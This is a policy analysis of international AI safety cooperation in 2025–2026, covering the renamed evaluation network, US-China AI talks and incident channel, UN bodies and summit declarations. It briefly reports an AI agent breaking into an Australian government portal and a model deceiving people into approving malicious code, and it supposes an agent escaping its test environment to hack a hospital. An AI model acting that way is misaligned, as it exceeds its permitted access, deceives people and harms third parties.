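*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya went from labelling answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new fraud tasks, but the records do not show it running a model in any of the tests. They do not show Canada running one either, so national wealth does not fully explain how the work was divided. The arrangement may have suited both countries, but taking part did not necessarily leave an institute able to repeat the test by itself, which matters if the larger members lose interest.

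The United States helped lead the first test but did not take part in the third. The published report on the second does not list it as a participant, although Adan and colleagues appear to count it as one. Either way, the United States, which had founded and chaired the network, stopped contributing to its main practical work within months of the change of government in Washington.

None of the three exercises covered biological weapons. The American and British institutes did their more sensitive joint work as a pair. In late 2024 they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. This was much closer to what Sunak had announced at Bletchley, but only two of the ten members took part, and they did so with the developers'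 permission.

The network published three joint tests in the nine months to July 2025, but Adan and colleagues found none from the following sixteen months.

### A new name and a smaller purpose

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). The British and American institutes, the two members with the most experience of testing frontier models, had already removed the word from their own names, so the network's old name no longer fitted them.

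Britain became the network's coordinator, and all ten members stayed. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* now gives the network's purpose as building "internationally recognised approaches for measuring and evaluating" the capabilities of advanced AI. British officials linked this mainly to public trust, which they expected to help people adopt AI. A year earlier, the members had written about understanding the risks of advanced AI and reducing harm.

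In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, and it seems unlikely that any government would object to them. Its members agreed that evaluators should know why they are running a test, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, state how uncertain the results are and consider different languages and cultures.

According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members and companies had not settled whether evaluators should use risk models, which are accounts of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. Participants pointed out that some evaluations do not measure risk at all, which is true of a maths benchmark. But a test of whether a model could help someone release a pathogen is only worth running if the institute has an account of how that harm might happen.

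In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for independent evaluators who want to run existing tests that a computer can mark. It explains how to choose a benchmark, get a model to perform at its best, and find errors in the test. A new institute with a small budget could use it immediately.

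The guide does not cover several kinds of test that matter most for severe risks: attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and tests of how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. It also leaves out agents and how to interpret results. The authors say these areas are important and later guides may cover them, but they had practical reasons to start with the simplest case. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

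Individual members have gone a little further. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about testing methods, but said that evaluators should withhold sensitive material on weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks. France's institute recommended that evaluators with limited resources begin by asking which decision a test would inform and what result would change that decision. These papers are useful, but they do not bind the rest of the network.

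### Less political, or only narrower?

The network may have survived because it became less political. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree that a test should be repeatable. All ten members stayed through a change of government in Washington, the American refusal to sign in Paris and the quarrel over Greenland. American officials hosted the San Diego meeting and publicized its results, which they probably would not have done for a body they saw as an attempt at global governance.

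But the American government gave openly political reasons for taking part. It said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it aimed to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China had never been a member, so the network had not had to manage the relationship between the United States and China, the most difficult in AI. China looks less likely to apply than it did in 2024, now that one of the network's leading members has declared this aim.

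The other explanation, which has stronger evidence, is that the network survived by doing less. In Seoul, leaders had suggested monitoring incidents and sharing information about the risks of particular models, but the network's public work in 2026 was about how to run and report tests. Institutes may share more in private, but no joint result published since July 2025 shows whether a particular model is dangerous.

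The narrowing began under the Biden administration, before Trump took office and the network was renamed. The members chose school maths for their first test because they wanted to compare methods before attempting anything harder. The five-point gap in their results showed that this was sensible. A technical network could reasonably spend two years on measurement if its members then used the methods on severe risks together. The planned work on agents will be an early sign of whether they intend to.

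The science report, by contrast, continued to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and in February 2026 the United States declined to back it. Ten days later, NIST was promoting the network's list of good practices. The administration may have had other reasons for declining, and two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that it was easier to keep the United States involved in measuring AI than in a shared account of its dangers.

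Even good relations within the network do not guarantee access to models. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026), a newsletter that relays a Reuters story, reports that Washington asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute but had dropped the request by October 2026. Another member's request had therefore put the institute, which coordinates the network, at risk of losing early access to the most capable models. Its guide to automated tests would still have been usable, since anyone can download a public benchmark, but evaluators would have had to wait for the models to be released.

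## Safety cooperation outside the summits in 2026

China never joined the network of institutes, and the United States stopped backing the science report, so neither project gave the two leading AI powers a place to talk to each other about dangerous AI. They began talking about it directly in 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments have agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, through which each would tell the other about dangerous AI events. Officials have described further agreements in speeches and interviews. The United Nations also held its first global meeting on AI governance that year, and each of the two powers formed its own group of countries.

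### The earlier talks, and two years without any

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI for the first time in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

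The two governments seem to have wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them much like earlier climate talks with the United States, partly as a technical discussion and partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If the wider relationship worsens, China could interrupt the AI talks, just as it suspended the climate talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives.

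In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI before the new talks. It covers the most dangerous decision, but either military could still use AI to interpret radar data or recommend targets to the people deciding. Neither gained a way to check what the other does.

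The Geneva channel ended with the Biden administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the Americans had staffed it. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published in September 2026, calls it remarkable that China and the United States had gone more than two years without official talks while AI developed so quickly and incidents became more common. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

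### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The report gave no date or agenda for the talks. But Trump had invited Xi to Washington for the autumn, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so officials had a few months to prepare something for the presidents to announce.

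American media reported that the presidents' teams had planned to discuss three AI topics in Beijing: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The Wire China noted that nobody had officially confirmed the list. Two of the reported topics were versions of the severe risks that governments had named at Bletchley Park. The other, autonomous weapons, is the kind of military subject the summits avoid.

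Researchers advised the two governments to start small. Brookings proposed that each side share its methods for handling a short list of narrowly defined risks that engineers can treat as technical problems. It suggested that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust, and that any talks about American export controls on chips should be separate. The advice is sensible if distrust is the main obstacle, but it postpones the decisions that would constrain anyone, and governments can spend years building trust without reaching them.

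### The incidents and warnings of the summer

Several events between May and September made AI more urgent for the US and Chinese governments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) lists two incidents. In June, an AI agent from OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

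Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that can improve itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Amodei argued that such regulation would require the United States and China to cooperate, and that other countries should actively prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

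Neither government welcomed the warnings at first. Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China catch up. China's leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to keep America ahead. Each side suspected that the other would gain from a slowdown, much the same fear that Guest had described in 2023 as an obstacle to a bargain. Both governments softened their tone before the Washington summit.

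The two presidents had agreed to talk in May, before either incident, so neither prompted that decision. The incidents better explain the result of the talks, an arrangement for the two countries to warn each other. This was an obvious thing to ask for after a summer in which AI agents had broken into a foreign government's system and deceived strangers. Apart from AI, both governments wanted to steady a relationship that a trade war had damaged the year before.

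### The first dialogue, inside the trade talks

China and the United States held the first round of their new AI dialogue in September, during their eighth round of trade talks. He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, announced it on 24 September and said that China would follow up through the same trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

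Diplomats and national security officials had led the talks in 2024, but the main American voice in 2026 was the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Before the summit, Bessent concentrated on setting up the incident channel, and the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

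The trade mechanism meets often and has the presidents' attention, which the Geneva channel lacked by the end. The choice of the Treasury also makes some sense, because Trump had given it work on AI security in an executive order of 2 June, including a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. But the arrangement puts safety in the same negotiation as tariffs, rare earths and farm exports. Either government could hold up the AI talks to gain something on trade, and a collapse of the trade talks could end the AI talks too, even if neither government wanted that.

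### Washington, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to China's account of the talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. At the end of the visit, each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both, and the table shows how the two texts differ.

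| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of "SI" | To exchange views on risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
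| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts probably have the same scope, despite their different names for the technology. An "SI incident" would be very rare in the usual sense of "superintelligence", but Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two governments have not settled on a name, and they will probably find it harder to agree on which events are serious enough to report.

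The texts match in substance. Both governments promised an exchange of views, a date for the next exchange and a channel. They did not promise to limit what their companies build, to test models in any particular way or to let the other side inspect anything. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, noted that China's one-page statement was short on detail.

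The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. This is separate from the AI channel, although an accident involving an AI-controlled weapon could plausibly be handled under either. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw these working-level arrangements as an attempt to make the calmer relationship depend less on the two presidents.

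The Americans were careful to limit what they had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, who in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes from its test environment and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. To the hospital, this would look like a cyberattack from the United States. The incident channel is meant to get an explanation to Beijing before anyone there decides how to retaliate.

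The company would first have to notice what its agent had done and tell its government. American officials would then have to decide that the event was serious enough to report, and contact the right people in China. They would describe what had happened, say that nobody had ordered it, and ideally pass on technical details to help the hospital remove the intruder. Chinese officials would have to judge whether to believe the message and then warn whoever was at risk. The same steps would apply, with the countries' roles reversed, if a Chinese model caused the trouble.

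The governments have published no rules for any of these steps. The White House did not say what counts as an incident. As of 17 November, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Defining an incident will be hard. If officials set the bar low, the channel would carry so many reports of routine faults that people would stop reading them. The American proposal to report only threats to national security avoids that, but it might delay a warning until someone had worked out how bad the damage was. Governments could build on existing work. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report incidents in four categories of risk, New York has coordinated its definition with California's, and the OECD has a scheme for classifying AI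 incidents, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). China, which is not part of any of these efforts, would also have to accept the definition.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent forum alongside the channel, partly modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. American and Chinese officers have used that agreement since 1998 to discuss how to avoid accidents when their ships and aircraft meet. Godek and Elmgren think such talks last when officials meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and get something useful out of them. They also want the channel set up before a crisis, because the two governments are unlikely to agree on procedure during one.

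The maritime example is less encouraging than they suggest. China cancelled those meetings too during the Taiwan dispute of August 2022, and the two sides did not resume them until 2024. The officers therefore had no regular meetings while encounters at sea were especially tense. A government can also leave a message unanswered.

Even a channel that worked perfectly would have limits:

- It can carry only what the sender knows. American developers give the government early access to models voluntarily, for up to 30 days before release under Trump's June order, and a company that misses an incident or hides it leaves officials with nothing to report.
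- The receiver has little way to check the message. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could describe it as an accident with an AI agent.
- A warning does not undo anything, least of all the release of an open-weight model.
- Other countries are outside it. When OpenAI's agent got into the Australian portal, a line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia.

The channel also does nothing to slow development or make a model safer before release. Its narrower purpose, as Bessent fairly described it, is to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". That is still worthwhile because an AI agent can act across borders within minutes and without anyone's instruction, and a government that mistakes a malfunction for an attack may attack in response.

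### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent had raised expectations before the third meeting. In a speech in New York on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The exchange on testing could matter most in the long run, because China has not taken part in the institutes' joint work on testing methods.

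Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). That day Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

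The agreement does not define the phrase, so it would be hard to tell whether either country had kept to it. The phrase could refer to the incident channel the two countries already had, safety rules each would set at home, or joint limits on the most dangerous systems. The agreement does suggest that Trump's position had shifted somewhat, since in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails.

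On the same day, Trump told APEC leaders that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted him with Xi in its headline. Xi had urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's two statements do not contradict each other, because he has consistently objected to multilateral rules, and a private arrangement with Xi would be bilateral.

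The clearest claim about Shenzhen came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the major achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report.

The agreement is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the second wording would leave room for a drone that chooses its own small targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because a soldier who approves a hundred machine-made recommendations an hour is involved in each decision but may not control any of them.

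In June, Trump had already ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The directive binds American forces, unlike a remark on television, so its wording is a better guide to what the government means by human involvement.

### What is in writing

The evidence is strongest for the dialogue and the incident channel, because both governments published texts announcing them. The evidence for the agreement on military decisions is the account of Bessent, who had just returned from Shenzhen and had a reason to present the trip as a success. The evidence for the "minimum guardrails" is an interview with Trump, who himself said they had no agreed content.

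China and the United States may still put more of what they agree in writing. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and Xi said that keeping up the momentum depended on concrete action to carry out what the presidents had agreed, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If the plan covers AI, with named officials and dates, it will be stronger evidence of cooperation than anything the presidents have told reporters.

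The promised November exchange was still due on 17 November, and there is no confirmation that it took place. The presidents discussed AI two days later, and the governments might count their meeting as the exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. A conversation of that length, apparently mostly about trade and Iran, would have left little time to compare methods of testing models. Officials may also have met without announcing it, as in September, when China reported the first round only afterwards.

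Since Bessent's interview, neither government has announced further steps on AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They have tariff cuts to settle there, and their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027.

### Tighter chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from chips they could not buy. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can still buy is the H200, which requires a licence and which Bessent described as second-tier. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips.

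Bessent saw no conflict between the controls and the talks. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, and that this competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions. His view has some merit, since two rivals can agree to avoid an accidental war without agreeing on anything else, and the restrictions did not stop Xi from meeting Trump.

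The chip controls still make wider cooperation less likely. A government that expects to stay ahead by denying its rival chips has little reason to accept limits on its own developers, and the rival has reason to suspect that any safety rule is another way to hold it back. AI is already among the hardest subjects between the two countries. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thought they might prefer to begin with farm trade because it was relatively easy and could build some trust.

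### The UN's scientific panel

The UN began its own work on AI governance in 2026 with two new bodies created by the General Assembly, a scientific panel and a forum for governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all the UN's regions. Its co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the science report that came out of Bletchley Park. In early July the panel published a preliminary report, which Tanner and colleagues summarise.

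The panel's central argument is that governments need evidence before they can regulate AI well, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. According to the panel, the amount of software work that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. At that rate, the amount of work would grow about three- to sixfold in the ten months between the UN forum's first session and its second.

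The panel also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other UN members. It concluded that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to the finished products.

The panel's report covers much more than severe risks. Its seven areas include the economy, human rights and child safety, and it documents links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users. Like the Bletchley science report, it recommends no policies, because the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Participants in an expert discussion on 23 July, whom Tanner and colleagues quote anonymously, thought the two reports showed growing agreement about the risks, including biosecurity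 and cyberattacks. This agreement is less impressive than it would be between independent groups, because Bengio leads both reports.

### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Governments discussed the panel's findings at the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 UN member states, and companies, researchers and campaign groups also took part. The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global system of governance and warned against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future, a reference to the slang term for having AI write software without checking it closely. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons and proposed a pledge on child safety.

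Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the forum's four themes, along with the opportunities and effects of AI, the divide between countries, and human rights and oversight. Some participants in the July discussion found the debate abstract and could not see where it would lead. Others thought the forum had given governments in developing countries their first real opportunity to shape global rules.

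The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. In New Delhi five months earlier, Kratsios, who runs that office, had criticised the UN dialogue for its atmosphere of fear. By sending an adviser, the administration took part without giving the forum much weight. The European Commission sent Roberto Viola, a director-general, who argued for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

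During the preparations, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months and compared what different groups wanted. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with training, infrastructure and skills. Most other groups put safety first.

Governments can put other needs ahead of severe AI risks without believing that AI is safe. Few have a frontier developer to regulate, and many lack the staff and computers to test a model or to use one well. A health ministry whose clinics lack reliable electricity has more immediate problems than loss of control over AI. Capacity-building can also help with safety, because a country needs trained people before it can run a test or report an incident. But a forum of 193 governments tends to spend its time on what most of them want, and severe risks were not most governments' priority in this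 case.

The dialogue may not last long enough to change this. The General Assembly gave the scientific panel a three-year remit but has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel's next annual report will inform that session. Unless governments extend the dialogue's mandate, there will be no dedicated meeting to discuss the panel's later findings.

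Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions without creating new rules. They agreed that any forum would be more likely to succeed if the United States took part seriously.

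### Groupings around each power, and the G7

China and the United States were building separate international groups, neither mainly about safety. In Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Tanner and colleagues' participants noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and considered it more for show than a source of commitments. The American counterpart is Pax Silica, the alliance on chip supply that India had joined during its summit. It gained ten partners in June, including Germany and the EU, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting AI-driven growth. Many members wanted assurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Several participants worried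 that the two groups would push other countries to choose a side, which would make it harder to reach any safety agreement that needs both powers.

The G7 came closer to the subject of safety at its summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. President Macron invited the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral, to a working lunch with the leaders. The talks on AI covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders made their most definite commitments on protecting children, including action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. They did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 scheme under which developers report how they manage risks, although officials had updated its reporting framework a month before.

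## Why the summits' agenda changed

Governments made severe risks central to the Bletchley Declaration but left them out of the New Delhi declaration. Hosts could change the subject because they alone control the agenda, and several had a reason to because they were competing for AI investment. The change of government in Washington probably affected the wording and signatories of the later texts more than it affected the agenda.

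### The four texts compared

The table answers the same five questions about the main text of each summit. The quotations come from copies published by the UK government, the Prime Minister of Canada and the Embassy of India in Belgrade, and from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The New Delhi total is based on the Indian foreign ministry's current list. An earlier promise counts as followed up only if governments reported on it or took a further step. A standing body counts regardless of its subject.

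| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| US and China both signed | Yes | No, China absent | No, US absent | Yes |
| Severe risks named | Yes: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No: "broad range of risks" | No: "risks of AI to information integrity" | No: "potential security aspects" |
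| Earlier promises followed up | Not applicable | Partly: "Building on the work laid out" | No: "we note the voluntary commitments" | No: "existing international and other initiatives" |
| Standing body created or renewed | Partly: "network of scientific research" | Yes: "an international network" | Yes: "network of Observatories" | Partly: "Trusted AI Commons" |

The Seoul column is the easiest to dispute because it covers only the leaders' declaration, which mentioned frontier AI but no severe risk. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU wrote about chemical and biological weapons and about models that evade human oversight. Coding the whole summit would therefore change the answer on severe risks to Yes. It might also make the answer on follow-up more favorable, because the ministers noted that the interim science report promised at Bletchley had come out.

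Other cells depend on how strict the reader is. Governments in Paris commended the first two summits, and a lenient reader could call that partial follow-up. "Potential security aspects" may have been a diplomatic phrase for the dangers governments had named openly in 2023. If only bodies that work on severe risks count, Paris and New Delhi both get a No in the last row. If attendance counts instead of signature, the United States and China pass at all four summits.

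These choices affect when the decline began but not the overall direction. In the leaders' texts alone, it began at Seoul, when Joe Biden was president and Britain was co-host. If the ministers' statement is included, it began in Paris.

### The change of government in Washington

The agenda began to change before Donald Trump was elected, so his return to office is probably not the cause, even though Vance dismissed safety as a subject in Paris and the United States refused to sign the summit statement there. On 21 May 2024, more than five months before the American election, the leaders at Seoul wrote that they looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". The summit's name no longer included the word "safety", and Biden's government endorsed the text. The working group that Singh and Verdier chaired, with its "broad lens" on governance, also started before the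 election.

The election may still have affected how much of the safety agenda survived. In January 2025, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Ben Clifford and colleagues, described safety work as a core part of the summit, within its track on trust. A month later, governments adopted a text that named no severe risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh's article for RUSI cited a report in The Times that the Americans had insisted on leaving out existential risk. If accurate, that would explain part of the change, but it is only one newspaper's account of private talks.

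Britain's refusal to sign the Paris text also fits poorly with the explanation that Trump's election changed the agenda. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, interprets the refusal as a possible sign that Britain wanted to defend what it had started at Bletchley. If so, the text was too weak for a government that did not share Trump's views. Britain may instead have been following Washington, in which case the election explains why Britain didn't sign but not why the agenda changed.

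Campos and Touzet's interpretation looks less plausible now, because a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which doesn't name severe risks either. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill quote Starmer's spokesperson as saying that Britain would only sign what was in its "national interest", but that explanation is consistent with almost any motive.

Washington's influence is easier to see in the New Delhi declaration, which avoided the subjects Kratsios criticised in his speech. India had its own reasons to prefer a summit about the spread of AI, but it also wanted the United States to sign, and stronger language on safety or governance would have put that at risk.

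### Hosts without a secretariat

In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues argued that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. A new host does not have to continue the previous host's work, and there is no permanent staff to carry it over. They also pointed out that the early hosts knew a lot about the safety of advanced AI, and that later hosts might not.

Switzerland's plans for the 2027 Geneva summit are another example of how a host can change a summit's emphasis without other governments' agreement. In February 2026, the Swiss president said the summit would focus on AI and international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. In August, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and did not mention international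 law.

Hosts' control over the agenda made it easy to change, but does not explain why South Korea, France and India all moved it towards innovation, growth and wider access. Something else must have made their choices similar, because if hosts were only following their own interests, and those interests had differed, one of them might have gone back to severe risks.

The memo's authors proposed splitting each summit into two tracks:

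- **Track 1** would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be the countries with the most AI capability, talent or relevant regulation, and leading companies would take part, perhaps as observers. A committee of members would set the agenda from a roadmap covering several years.
- **Track 2** would be open to many more countries and would be about using AI in the public interest. The host would set this agenda.

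The provisional list for Track 1 has the EU and 15 countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Governments would concentrate on Track 1 when negotiating political declarations. A host could still hold a trade fair or a conference on AI in farming, but could not drop severe risks from the agenda to make room for it.

The proposal also included several smaller reforms to support this. A small permanent team would work alongside the host's staff. Hosting would rotate between regions. Track 1 countries in each region would bid to host, and members would choose the host two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together. Between the annual summits, ministers and technical experts would meet to check progress on earlier promises.

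Governments have adopted the parts of the memo that restrict hosts the least. The Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit in 2027 and host in 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026), so hosts are now announced early and their roles overlap somewhat. Swiss officials told a meeting that Japan is also interested in hosting, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. This is an improvement on the months before the Paris summit, when GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* found no public plans for any later summit. The memo may not be the reason, since Britain had already lined up two future hosts at Bletchley.

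Governments have not adopted the two tracks or the permanent team. In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues again argued for both reforms and for technical meetings between summits. The summits are also getting further apart. The gap was about six and a half months before Seoul, nearly nine before Paris and twelve before New Delhi, and it will be sixteen before Geneva. Dennis and colleagues had thought a gap of six to nine months might suit the speed of AI development, but recognised that senior politicians would struggle to meet that often.

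Partnership on AI has promised to track what governments and companies agreed at each summit, a job that a secretariat would have done under the memo's plan. Although a non-profit can publish a list of broken promises, it has no power to put them on the next meeting's agenda.

It is uncertain whether two tracks would have kept severe risks in the texts. The ten countries that endorsed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, and the EU, are all on the memo's list for Track 1, yet their declaration named no severe risk. The same group had made the testing agreement at Bletchley six months earlier, so a small group of leading AI countries may or may not address severe risks. Track 1 would include both the United States and China, and either could refuse to endorse language it disliked. A protected agenda would have forced governments to discuss severe risks in Paris and New Delhi, and made it more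 obvious if they had nothing to agree on.

Campos and Touzet supported the two-track idea but also suggested a fallback. They pointed to the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear energy, where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian uses at the height of the Cold War. Talking about the benefits brought the right experts together and led to a forum where they could also discuss the dangers. This suggests that an agenda about opportunity doesn't have to exclude safety. But the governments in Geneva sent technical experts to exchange knowledge, while much of the programme in Paris and New Delhi was about investment.

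### Wider membership

The number of endorsing countries roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, called it "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" and predicted that it would produce no meaningful agreement on governance. Before Bletchley, however, Chatham House had wanted a process that gave countries with little AI capacity a real voice. It is hard to give more countries a voice in a single meeting without crowding it, which is the problem Velasco and colleagues were trying to solve.

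Each additional government can object to a phrase or ask for a paragraph on its own concerns, so the final text keeps only wording that no government opposes. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, fits this pattern. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary were digital divides, capacity, human rights and the protection of children, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

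The summit texts fit less well with the idea that adding governments weakened the wording. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries produced a stronger text than the leaders of ten countries did, naming dangers that the leaders had left out. The Paris and New Delhi texts were also nearly final before the summits opened, so governments that joined at the end, such as Costa Rica, could not have weakened wording that others had already settled.

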